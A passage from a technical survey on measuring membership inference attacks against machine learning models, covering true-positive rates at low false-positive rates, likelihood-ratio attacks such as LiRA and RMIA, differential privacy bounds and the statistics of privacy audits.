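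Researchers took a few years to adopt the TPR at low FPRs as their measure. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) still set its threshold at an FPR of 10% and used the AUC as its overall measure. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" that average accuracy was the wrong measure and that researchers should look at the TPR at low FPRs. By 2026, 0.1% could be adopted with little justification, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) does so "following the Lira". *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses the TPR at very low FPRs to compare whole families of attacks, and notes that earlier attacks with access to a model's weights do worse than the best query-only attacks by this measure.

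Researchers agree much less on the exact rate than on the principle. *ReCaLL* (2024), on language models, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) both cite Carlini and colleagues but use 1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report results at 0.01% and at zero. A survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), recommends reporting both 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUC if the test set is large enough.

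*Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) objects that "low" has no fixed meaning, because the same rate corresponds to different numbers of records in different datasets. LiRA's 8.4% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 2,100 pictures, while its 1.4% on WikiText-103 corresponds to 7,000 sentences, and the number of wrong flags rises from 25 to 500. This is a fair reason to publish counts next to percentages. But the paper also treats any TPR above zero as a real leak, which is a mistake. Someone who flags one record in a thousand at random has a TPR of 0.1% and will catch about 25 of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 members without learning anything about them.

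### What to compare a record with

A tester has to decide what scores to expect from non-members before saying that a particular score would be surprising for one. The strongest attacks since 2021 differ mainly in how they set that expectation.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at about the same time as LiRA, describes several attacks. In Attack P, the tester measures the target model's losses on other records from the population. In Attack R, the tester measures the losses of other models, all trained without the record, on that record. For an FPR of α, the tester using Attack R finds the loss that only a share α of those models fall below, and flags the record if the target model's loss is lower still. In Attack D, the tester trains new models on the target's outputs to try to imitate models trained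 on the target's own data minus the record.

Suppose the target model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9, and reference models trained without it give it 0.6 on average. With Attack R, the tester counts how many reference models reach 0.9 on this photograph. With Attack P, the tester counts how many other photographs reach 0.9 on the target model. RMIA combines the two comparisons: this photograph's probability is 1.5 times its reference average, and the tester counts how many other photographs have a smaller ratio. (The full version includes models trained with the photograph in its average, and the offline version adjusts for their absence.)

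The example shows how Attacks P and R can fail. Attack P, like the plain loss threshold, misclassifies easy photographs as members. Attack R avoids that error, but if the target model is better than the reference models, it will assign unusually high probabilities to all sorts of photographs, including ones it never saw, which Attack R can then misclassify as members. RMIA corrects for this by comparing each photograph's ratio with those of other photographs, so a ratio of 1.5 is unremarkable if most of the others are also about 1.5.

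The FPR also measures different things in different attacks, so two auditors who both report 0.1% could be making different claims. In Attack R, it is the share of models trained without a given record for which the test would wrongly flag that record as a member. In Attack P and RMIA, it is the share of records outside a given model's training set that the test would wrongly flag as members.

Attack R lets the tester choose the FPR in advance, which Ye and colleagues saw as a practical advantage. Carlini and colleagues had measured LiRA by trying every threshold on records whose membership they knew and reading off the TPR where the FPR came to 0.1%. A developer can do this, but a real attacker doesn't know which records are members and, as Ye and colleagues put it, "does not sweep thresholds". RMIA offers a similar advantage in its simplest form, where a tester who wants an FPR of 0.1%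 flags records that score higher than 99.9% of the comparison records.

Attack R needs many reference models to reach low false-positive rates. With N of them, its threshold can't reach a rate below 1/N without some extrapolation, so 256 models are too few for 0.1%. Ye and colleagues used 999 and smoothed the distribution to go lower. LiRA needs fewer because it assumes a bell curve and calculates the tail from the formula, which works as long as the tail has that shape.

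On a dataset of shopping records, Attacks R and D caught more than ten times as many members at low FPRs as Attack P. Attack D had the highest AUC, but Attack R did slightly better at low FPRs. A comparison by Zarifzadeh and colleagues on CIFAR-10 shows a sharper conflict between the two measures. With one reference model, Attack R had an AUC of 64% and offline LiRA only 53%, but at an FPR of 0.01% LiRA caught 0.48% of members and Attack R caught 0.07%. RMIA did better than either attack on both measures, with an AUC of 69% and 1.19% of members caught.

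With 254 reference models, the online versions of LiRA and RMIA performed much more similarly. On CIFAR-10, RMIA identified 4.3% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, compared with 3.4% for LiRA, and their AUCs were almost the same. On CIFAR-100, LiRA had a slightly higher AUC and RMIA had a slightly higher TPR, but the differences were smaller than the variation between target models.

### Likelihood-ratio attacks in 2026

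Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, explains why the number of shadow models affects which attack does better. He shows that LiRA and the simplest form of RMIA are versions of the same likelihood ratio. RMIA estimates one number for each record, its typical score. LiRA estimates four, the mean and variance of each of its two curves. The extra numbers describe the scores more accurately if there is enough data to estimate them, but otherwise they mostly add noise. With eight shadow models, LiRA would have to estimate each variance from about four values.

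Brännvall tested this on 12 combinations of dataset and model, with between 4 and 254 shadow models. At low FPRs, the simpler attacks did better with few shadow models and the more complex ones did better with many. The order changed somewhere between 32 and 64 shadow models. With eight, the simpler attacks had higher TPRs at 0.1% and 1% FPR in all 12 cases, but the more complex attacks had higher AUCs in four.

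His own attack, BaVarIA, estimates the variances differently. LiRA's published code uses one variance for all records when there are fewer than 64 shadow models, and a separate variance for each record otherwise. BaVarIA blends the two, giving more weight to the record's own variance as the number of shadow models grows. With 16 or more shadow models, one version matched or beat LiRA on average. In the offline setting, BaVarIA beat LiRA in 10 of the 12 cases.

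*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun et al., 2026) combines LiRA's score with RMIA's comparisons. A record's logits often vary less between models that trained on it than between models that didn't. LiRA's ratio picks up this signal, which RMIA misses, so the paper's attack, PL-MIA, scores each record with LiRA's ratio. It then compares the record's score with those of other records, as RMIA does. RMIA counts only how many comparisons the record wins, regardless of the margin. PL-MIA instead turns each difference in score into a p-value p and averages tan(π(0.5 − p)) over all the comparisons.

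This quantity is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 318 when p is 0.001, and it grows very quickly as p shrinks further. A few very small p-values can therefore outweigh many that are close to 0.5. Under idealised conditions, the formula also gives the threshold. For an FPR of 0.1%, a record is flagged if its average exceeds 318. Niu and colleagues report that the real FPR stayed below the intended one when those conditions held only approximately.

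On CIFAR-100, the online version of PL-MIA identified 16.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 12.7% for RMIA and 11.6% for LiRA. Their AUCs were 92.1%, 91.0% and 91.5% respectively, so the improvement would be barely noticeable from AUC alone.

### Other ways to summarise a test

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, argue that the choice of measure should depend on how bad false alarms and misses are. They reserve balanced accuracy for cases where the two are about equally bad. Such cases seem rare in privacy and copyright, where one mistake is usually much worse than the other.

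The AUC has advantages that its critics tend to underrate. It uses the whole curve, so nobody has to choose an FPR, and it reflects a small leak that affects every member. It is also steadier than the TPR at very low FPRs. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran online RMIA against ten CIFAR-10 models, the standard deviation of the AUC was about 2% of its distance above chance. The standard deviation of the TPR was 11% of the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, and 19% at an FPR of zero. For an auditor with a few hundred test records, the AUC may be the only number worth reporting. But it can miss large differences at low FPRs, where they matter most. Carlini and colleagues tried variants of LiRA that had AUCs between 68% and 72% but whose TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

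A partial AUC measures the area under only the low-FPR end of the curve. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) calls it a middle ground between the full AUC and a single point, and *LeakBoost* (2026) recommends it as more stable and more informative. A partial AUC should depend less than a single point does on where a few high-scoring non-members fall. But the auditor still has to choose where the low end stops. If it stops at 1%, more than nine-tenths of the area comes from FPRs above 0.1%, so the result depends little on performance at the strictest thresholds.

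Some people want to find nearly every member and don't mind false alarms. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a copyright owner looking for all the works a model might have used, and a developer removing unauthorised material from a training corpus. They need the true-negative rate at a low false-negative rate, such as the share of non-members a test correctly clears when it catches 99.9% of members. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) already reported this figure next to the TPR at 0.1% FPR. One attack it examined, which uses only the model's chosen label, scored 0.1% on the first and 0.12% on the second, so it was close to useless for either purpose.

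A test can be good at clearing non-members but bad at identifying members, or the reverse. The loss threshold that caught no CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1% could still clear some material for a developer, because the 1% of pictures with the highest losses were all non-members. Clearing a large share of non-members while still catching almost every member is much harder. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart, a test that catches 99.9% of members clears only 1.8% of non-members, and someone has to check the rest by hand. A copyright owner who screens a catalogue this way gets a list of works to investigate, but would need a test with few false positives before accusing anyone.

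## What does differential privacy imply about which false-positive rate to use?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. This limit is equivalent to a cap on the TPR of every possible membership test at every FPR, so it doesn't single out 0.1%. The most informative FPR depends on how strong a guarantee the auditor is checking and how many records they have.

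### A cap on every membership test

Let S be a training set that contains a certain record, and let S′ be the same set without it. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier any result can become when the record is added or removed, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in 100,000. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's own randomness, such as noise that the developer adds during training.

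A membership test flags the record for some outputs and not for others. If E is the set of outputs for which it does, the left side is the test's TPR and the probability on the right is its FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Taking E to be the outputs for which the test doesn't flag the record, and swapping the datasets, gives a mirror-image bound:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a membership test's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ, and its true-negative rate is at most e^ε times its false-negative rate, plus δ. The second bound limits how many non-members a test can clear while missing few members. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when both bounds hold for every test and every pair of datasets that differ in one record. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) credits Wasserman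 and Zhou (2010) and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2017) with showing that differential privacy can be expressed in terms of hypothesis tests.

With δ small enough to ignore, the highest possible TPRs are:

| ε | At 0.001% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027% | 0.27% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.055% | 5.5% | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, a guarantee with ε = 1 makes membership tests almost useless, while one with ε = 8 places almost no limit on them. At an FPR of 0.001%, however, no test can catch more than 3% of members under the ε = 8 guarantee. The first bound restricts the TPR only at FPRs below roughly e^(−ε), which is 37% for ε = 1, 1.8% for ε = 4 and 0.03% for ε = 8. An auditor who wants to use this bound to refute a claim of ε = 8 therefore has to measure the TPR at an FPR well below 0.1%.

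δ also sets a floor on the useful FPR. A δ of one in 100,000 hardly changes the cap on the true-positive rate at an FPR of 0.1%, but it is as large as an FPR of 0.001%. An algorithm that published its entire training set once in 100,000 runs and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and this δ, and a test could exploit those rare runs without any false positives.

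The caps are worst cases, so a large ε doesn't mean an attack will succeed. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci) cites Carlini and colleagues' observation that models with guarantees as weak as ε > 5,000 still have some defence against membership inference.

### Why one point can't describe the curve

Dong and colleagues replaced the two numbers with a curve. Their trade-off function f gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve at each FPR. An algorithm is f-differentially private if no test on any pair of neighbouring datasets does better than f. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio test achieves the best possible curve for each pair.

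Gaussian differential privacy is the version in which f comes from two bell curves of equal width, a distance μ apart, as in the earlier example. A developer can achieve it by adding normally distributed noise to a statistic. If one record can change the statistic by at most Δ, noise with a standard deviation of Δ/μ is enough. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline, and think μ = 6 guarantees almost no privacy. They also proved a central limit theorem, which shows that the combined curve of many small private steps approaches the Gaussian one. Noisy training consists of many such steps, so the bell curves are a sensible approximation for it, though the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training without noise.

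A single pair of ε and δ can badly overstate what such an algorithm leaks. With μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Dong and colleagues' conversion formula gives an ε of about 4.4. That pair would permit a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the best test on the algorithm reaches only 1.8%. Describing the curve exactly takes infinitely many pairs, one δ for each ε.

The ranking of two algorithms can also depend on the FPR, as it did for models A and B earlier. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that two trade-off functions can be incomparable, because neither lies above the other everywhere. Suppose two algorithms each hide one bit, such as whether someone is in a dataset. The first uses randomised response with ε = 2, so it reports the true bit 88% of the time and flips it otherwise. The second adds Gaussian noise with μ = 1. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best test identifies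 0.74% of members under the first algorithm and 1.8% under the second. At 10%, it identifies 74% under the first and 39% under the second. An auditor who looked only at 0.1% would recommend randomised response, even though it reveals far more to an attacker who accepts a 10% FPR.

### Turning errors into a lower bound on ε

A developer who claims differential privacy normally has a proof that ε is at most some value. The proof may contain a mistake, or the code may not match it. An audit instead runs a membership test and finds the smallest ε consistent with the test's errors. Rearranging the first bound and ignoring δ gives ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR).

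LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 gives a lower bound on ε of ln 84, or about 4.4. Its TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001% gives ln 2,200, or about 7.7. The classifier's developer had made no privacy claim, but the first result would have contradicted a claim of ε = 4, and the second a claim of ε = 7. The attack and the kind of model are the same in both cases, and the lower FPR gives a higher bound because LiRA's TPR falls more slowly than the FPR.

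These are point estimates, however, and an audit needs a bound that is unlikely to be too high by chance. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, describe the usual method. The auditor calculates upper confidence limits for the FPR and for the rate of misses, commonly with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution. The lower bound on ε is then the larger of

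ln[(1 − δ − upper limit on misses) / upper limit on FPR] and

ln[(1 − δ − upper limit on FPR) / upper limit on misses].

Suppose an audit flags 2,100 of 25,000 members and 25 of 25,000 non-members, which matches LiRA's rates at a 0.1% FPR. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for each limit, the FPR could be as high as 0.148% and the TPR as low as 8.1%, so the bound falls from 4.4 to 4.0. Suppose a stricter threshold then flags 550 members and no non-members. The FPR could still be as high as 0.015%, so the bound is 4.9, well below the 7.7 calculated from the estimated rates.

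The second formula uses the other end of the curve, which the TPR at 0.1% FPR ignores. The CIFAR-10 loss threshold identified no members at that rate, but it correctly labelled the 1% of pictures with the highest losses as non-members. If those were 500 of the 25,000 non-members and none of the 25,000 members, the same calculation gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.8. So an attack with a TPR of zero at 0.1% FPR can still refute a claim of ε = 4. Differential privacy protects people from having either their presence or their absence revealed, though a patient or an author may care less about absence.

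The number of records limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. With n non-members and no false positives, the true FPR could still be as high as about 3.7/n, so even a perfect test can demonstrate an ε of at most about ln(n/3.7). That limit is 5.6 for 1,000 non-members and 7.9 for 10,000.

It also determines which FPR is best. The next table applies the first bound to an algorithm that has a Gaussian trade-off function with μ = 1. The last two columns assume that the auditor fixes the threshold in advance and has independent observations whose error counts equal their expected values.

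| FPR | Bound from exact rates | Bound with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members | Bound with 100,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

When the rates are known exactly, a lower FPR always gives a higher bound here. With 1,000 records of each kind, an FPR of 1% gives the highest bound of the four, and 0.1% gives a lower bound than 10%. With 100,000 of each, 0.1% gives the highest bound. An auditor should therefore choose the FPR after deciding which claim to test and how many observations to collect, but before looking at the results.

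Auditors who try many thresholds and report the best one need wider confidence intervals. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, found several papers whose intervals were invalid because they were meant for a single point, although the papers had estimated the whole curve. One remedy is to choose the threshold on separate shadow models. Other papers reported no intervals.

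An auditor who tests a Gaussian guarantee can draw stronger conclusions from the same data. With the 1,000 records of each kind and an FPR of 10%, the confidence limits are 12.0% for the FPR and 35.9% for the TPR, and two bell curves must be at least 0.81 standard deviations apart to produce them. This refutes any claim of Gaussian differential privacy with μ below 0.81, whatever the shape of the real trade-off curve. If the real trade-off curve is Gaussian, it also implies an ε of at least 3.4 at a δ of one in 100,000, compared with 1.1 from the direct method. Most of that gain comes from assuming the shape of the tail instead of observing it.

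Annamalai and colleagues recommend auditing the Gaussian guarantee or the full curve where possible, and note that some papers report an ε without making clear that they got it this way. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) used a Gaussian audit on two algorithms that generate synthetic data. It achieved the first tight audit of them under strong privacy guarantees, meaning that the measured lower bound came close to the theoretical upper bound.

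### Auditing with one training run

The intervals above assume independent observations. In a traditional audit, the developer trains a new model for each observation, with or without the target record. Annamalai and colleagues report that audits based on FPRs and miss rates need thousands of observations or more, and that auditors still needed around a thousand runs with improved statistics. Few developers can afford this for a large model. Testing thousands of records on one model takes much less compute, but those records all influence the same weights, so their errors aren't independent.

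*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) solved this problem with random inclusion.

1. Choose a set of test examples, known as canaries, and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once on the included canaries and the ordinary training data.
3. Give each canary a membership score.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones left out. Abstain on the rest.
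5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is 0, the chance of guessing any one coin correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently correct with that probability. The lower bound on ε is the largest value that the observed count rules out. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the point estimate of ε is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the lower bound with 95% confidence is about 1.6. Even if all 100 guesses were correct, the lower bound would be only about 3.5.

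The auditor never has to fix an FPR, but choosing how many guesses to make involves a similar compromise. The most confident guesses are more often right, but a few of them provide weaker evidence than many would. Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. DP-SGD limits each example's influence on every update and then adds Gaussian noise. With access to the weights throughout training, they showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the theoretical upper limit was 4.

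Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, obtained tighter estimates by testing a hypothesised trade-off curve instead of a single ε and δ. In their game, as described in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), the developer puts canaries into sets of K and trains on one random canary from each set, and the auditor guesses which ones were used.

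*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves that one-run audits can miss severe leaks even with the best possible guesses. It identifies three causes and gives an extreme example of each.

- An algorithm may expose only a few records. One that publishes a single random record from its training set has no privacy at all, but an auditor who has to guess about many records does little better than chance.
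- It may leak only on rare occasions. If an algorithm publishes everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, the auditor's expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2.
- The effects of several records may interfere. If the output is only whether the number of included records is odd or even, it reveals nothing about any one of them to someone who doesn't know the others. Someone who knows all the others can work out the last one exactly, and differential privacy has to protect against that person.

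Xiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about interference by treating each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel. They argued that auditing n canaries in one run requires at least n independent sources of noise. If a private algorithm adds separate noise to each of d coordinates, an auditor can place one canary in each. With far more canaries than coordinates, the guesses interfere, and Xiang and colleagues thought the results could only get worse.

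Keinan and colleagues, however, found that extra canaries can improve the lower bound on ε. In their experiment on DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates and a true ε of 2, the average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. Xiang and colleagues proved that extra canaries make the average guess less accurate, but an auditor who may abstain can choose the clearest cases from a larger pool. This benefit outweighed the interference between canaries until the coordinates became too crowded. Keinan and colleagues also proposed telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so that known canaries no longer obscure the remaining ones.

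Both bounds in that experiment are less than a third of the true value. One-run audits are tight for simple algorithms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a sum, but Annamalai and colleagues found that the best bound for DP-SGD was about 4.5 when the theoretical ε was 8. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the statistics and reports tighter bounds from 100 canaries than earlier methods obtained from nearly 2,500.

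A loose audit can still catch serious mistakes. Xiang and colleagues audited a flawed version of DP-SGD that divided each example's contribution by the batch size before limiting it, rather than after, and so gave much less privacy than claimed. Their audit detected the error at every privacy level they tested, whereas the original one-run method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. But a low bound from a loose audit is weak evidence of privacy, because the test may just have been poor.

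### What the auditor knows that an outsider doesn't

Differential privacy must hold against an attacker who knows the algorithm, the noise distribution and every record, and is unsure only whether the target record is in the dataset. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, point out that this attacker faces two simple hypotheses, because the output has one known distribution with the target record and another without it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma therefore applies exactly.

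A developer can come close to this position. It chooses the dataset and the canaries, and during private training it can inspect each noisy update, knowing the noise distribution because it added the noise. Exact likelihood ratios are harder to calculate from a neural network's final weights alone, and Annamalai and colleagues found that audits limited to those weights were rarely tight. But because the developer decides membership by coin flip, members and non-members still differ only by chance. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls this random assignment the key statistical assumption behind conventional audits.

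Kaissis and colleagues studied an attacker who has the rest of the training data but not the target record. This attacker doesn't know which way the record would move the model, so no single test is best. The same was true in the earlier case of a shift that could go either way.

By contrast, an author or publisher has the record but not the rest of the training data, so they have to average over all the datasets the developer might have used. Xiang and colleagues proved that this averaging can't make the two hypotheses easier to tell apart than the developer's guarantee allows.

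A published ε would limit how much evidence of membership any test on the model could provide. With δ = 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record in the training data as without it. If ε = 1, an output could multiply the odds of membership by at most about 2.7. The owner still couldn't work out a test's false-positive rate from ε.

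## How is a 0.1% false-positive rate measured, and does it hold for each record?

At an FPR of 0.1%, an auditor has very few false positives to count. With 1,000 non-members, the highest score alone sets the threshold, and a different 1,000 would give a different threshold. If the records are independent draws from the population, the true FPR of that threshold will be between 0.003% and 0.37% in 95% of cases. For the earlier pair of bell curves with a shift of 1, that range corresponds to reported TPRs from 0.1% to 4.6%, when the correct TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 1.8%.

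### Counting wrong flags

An auditor who fixes the threshold in advance, tests 3,000 non-members and flags none of them can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1%. If the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of no wrong flags in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. With one wrong flag, the auditor would need about 4,700 non-members to make the same claim.

For larger counts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of plausible FPRs. If the true FPR were at the upper limit, a test would produce the observed number of wrong flags or fewer 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, the test would produce that number or more 2.5% of the time.

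| Non-members tested | Wrong flags | 95% range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 0.065% to 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.11% |

Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members for CIFAR-10, and even in an experiment that large, the upper end of the interval around the FPR is more than twice the lower end. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) puts the same kind of interval around the TPR. Such an interval understates the uncertainty because it treats the threshold as fixed, although the threshold depends on a few high-scoring non-members.

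A reported TPR may also be due to chance. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, proposed a significance test for staff at secure research facilities, who decide whether a researcher may take a trained model off site. The null hypothesis is that the attack picks records at random. The p-value is the chance that random picking would find at least as many members as the attack did before reaching the permitted number of non-members.

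With 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and one wrong flag allowed, random picking finds at least four members first about one time in 16, and at least five about one time in 32. An attack therefore needs a TPR of at least 0.5% at 0.1% FPR to be significant at the 5% level. With 25,000 of each and 25 wrong flags, about 38 members are enough, a TPR of 0.15%. (As printed, Preen and Smith's formula omits the condition that the last pick is a non-member, so anyone reusing it should correct it first.)

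They ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, tree-based algorithm and settings. The TPR was significant for 451 of them at an FPR of 1%, and for only 97 at 0.1%. Three of the six datasets had fewer than 2,000 patients, so an attack would have had to work very well to reach significance. The few significant results prove little about any particular model, since a 5% test on 73,600 harmless combinations could produce up to 3,700 significant results by chance. The non-significant results don't show that a model is safe, either.

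### One model or one record

These counts give an FPR over many records for one trained model, as in Attack P by Ye and colleagues. The same threshold may give a different FPR on another model. Someone worried about a particular record needs the FPR over many models trained without it, as in Ye and colleagues' Attack R.

The average FPR can be very different from the FPR for a particular record. Suppose 99% of records each have an FPR of 0.01%, and the remaining 1% each have an FPR of 9%. The average is about 0.1%, but a record in the second group has a 9% chance of being wrongly flagged if it was not in the training data. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) starts from a single threshold that achieves the intended FPR across the population, then replaces it with thresholds that depend on the record.

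Measuring the FPR for one record requires a new model for every trial, as in a traditional privacy audit. Instead of the 3,000 non-members in the earlier calculation, the auditor needs 3,000 models trained without the record. If each model trains on a random half of the data, the auditor must train about 6,000 models, but can reuse them for every other record.

The distinction also affects which records a test picks out. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) repeated several attacks with different random choices and counted the members flagged every time. For most attacks, there were fewer than 10 at an FPR of 0.1% and fewer than 50 at 1%. Some members are bound to drop out, because one that an attack catches half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being flagged in all of ten repetitions. But an auditor who publishes the list from one run as "the vulnerable records"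 will mislead people. Jebreel and Sánchez similarly found that the sets LiRA flagged at extremely low FPRs reproduced poorly, while its ranking of records remained informative.

### What pooling the scores measures

To avoid training thousands of models, auditors usually train fewer, test many records on each, pool all the scores and choose one threshold. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, worked out what this procedure measures.

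For a threshold τ, let FPR(x, τ) be the share of models trained without record x for which x scores above τ. Averaging over the pooled list is the same as averaging over models for each record and then over records, so the pooled FPR is the average of FPR(x, τ) over all records. The pooled TPR is likewise the average of the per-record TPRs. Choosing τ so that the pooled FPR is 0.1% therefore fixes only the average, and individual records can have higher or lower rates.

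The rates vary even when the tester knows every likelihood ratio exactly. If a record's scores follow two bell curves of equal width with a shift of m, its ratio exceeds a cutoff k when the score exceeds m/2 + ln(k)/m. The FPR is the share of the non-members' curve above that point, so it depends on m. If the shift is 1 for a third of records, 2 for another third and 4 for the rest, a cutoff of about 50 gives an average FPR of 0.1%.

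| Shift | FPR with one cutoff for all | TPR with one cutoff for all | TPR with every record held at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.155% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 0.145% | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| Average | 0.1% | 33.9% | 32.5% |

The pooled TPR at a 0.1% FPR is higher than the average TPR when each record is held to that rate separately. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) describes the average-record game as a test in which the tester observes a record and a model's output together. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of this kind applies a single cutoff on the exact likelihood ratio to all records. This cutoff allows more false positives on records where doing so identifies more members, and fewer on other records. The pooled TPR therefore suits an attacker who wants to expose as many people as possible, whoever they are,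 but it doesn't describe a test with a 0.1% FPR for each person's record.

Jälkö's team proposed putting the scores on a common scale before pooling them.

1. For each record, find the mean and standard deviation of its scores from models trained without it.
2. Subtract that mean from all the record's scores and divide by that standard deviation.
3. Reverse the sign if the record's average score is lower in models trained with it.
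4. Pool the rescaled scores and choose one threshold.

If non-member scores are normally distributed, rescaling gives every record the same non-member distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives each record an FPR of 0.1%. Offline LiRA rescales scores similarly. When a record's member and non-member scores have different spreads, the threshold is no longer the most powerful test, but its FPR is still 0.1%.

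At 0.1%, the correction depends heavily on the estimated mean and standard deviation and on the shape of the tail. If a tester estimates the mean and standard deviation from 32 models and then flags a new model's standardised score when it is above 3.09, the average FPR will be about 0.24%, even if the scores are normally distributed.

To check the method, Jälkö and colleagues trained 4,096 models in each setting and estimated the TPR separately for every record. They used TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on census records, and image models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Simple pooling overestimated the average per-record TPR in every setting, while the rescaled scores followed it closely, even with only 64 models. They made this comparison at an FPR of 1%, so it doesn't show how accurate the correction is at 0.1%. If half of the 4,096 models leave out a given record, an FPR of 1% allows about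 20 false positives for that record, but 0.1% allows only two.

### Drawing every training set from the same pool

The same paper found another bias, which affects the scores before anyone pools them. In theory, each shadow model trains on a fresh sample from the population, but auditors usually train them on random halves of one dataset, and any two halves share about half their records. This overlap makes the models too similar, so a record's scores vary too little from one model to the next.

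A standard approximation from survey statistics describes this effect. If each training set contains N of the pool's N₊ records, the variance is multiplied by f = 1 − N/N₊. With half the pool, f is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 71% of what it should be, and the gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, looks 1.41 times as wide. For a record with a true shift of one standard deviation, the apparent AUC would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, and the apparent TPR at 0.1% FPR from 1.8% to 4.7%.

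Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction divides each estimated variance by f. The auditor also has to correct the scores used to measure the attack, by multiplying each score's distance from its group's mean by 1/√f. This step uses the record's true membership, so an auditor can do it but an attacker can't.

The simple correction can go too far, because some of the variation has nothing to do with the pool. Training the same model twice on the same data can give different scores if, for example, the starting weights are random. The more careful correction splits the observed variance into two parts:

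observed variance = f × (variance from sampling the data) + (remaining variance).

An auditor can estimate the variance from sampling and the variance from the remaining sources by training models on two different fractions of a pool. In an invented example, the observed variance is 0.75 when each training set is half the pool and 0.95 when it is a tenth. The values of f are 0.5 and 0.9, so sampling and the remaining sources each contribute 0.5, and the correct total is 1. The simple correction would divide 0.75 by 0.5 to get 1.5, which makes the record look safer than it is.

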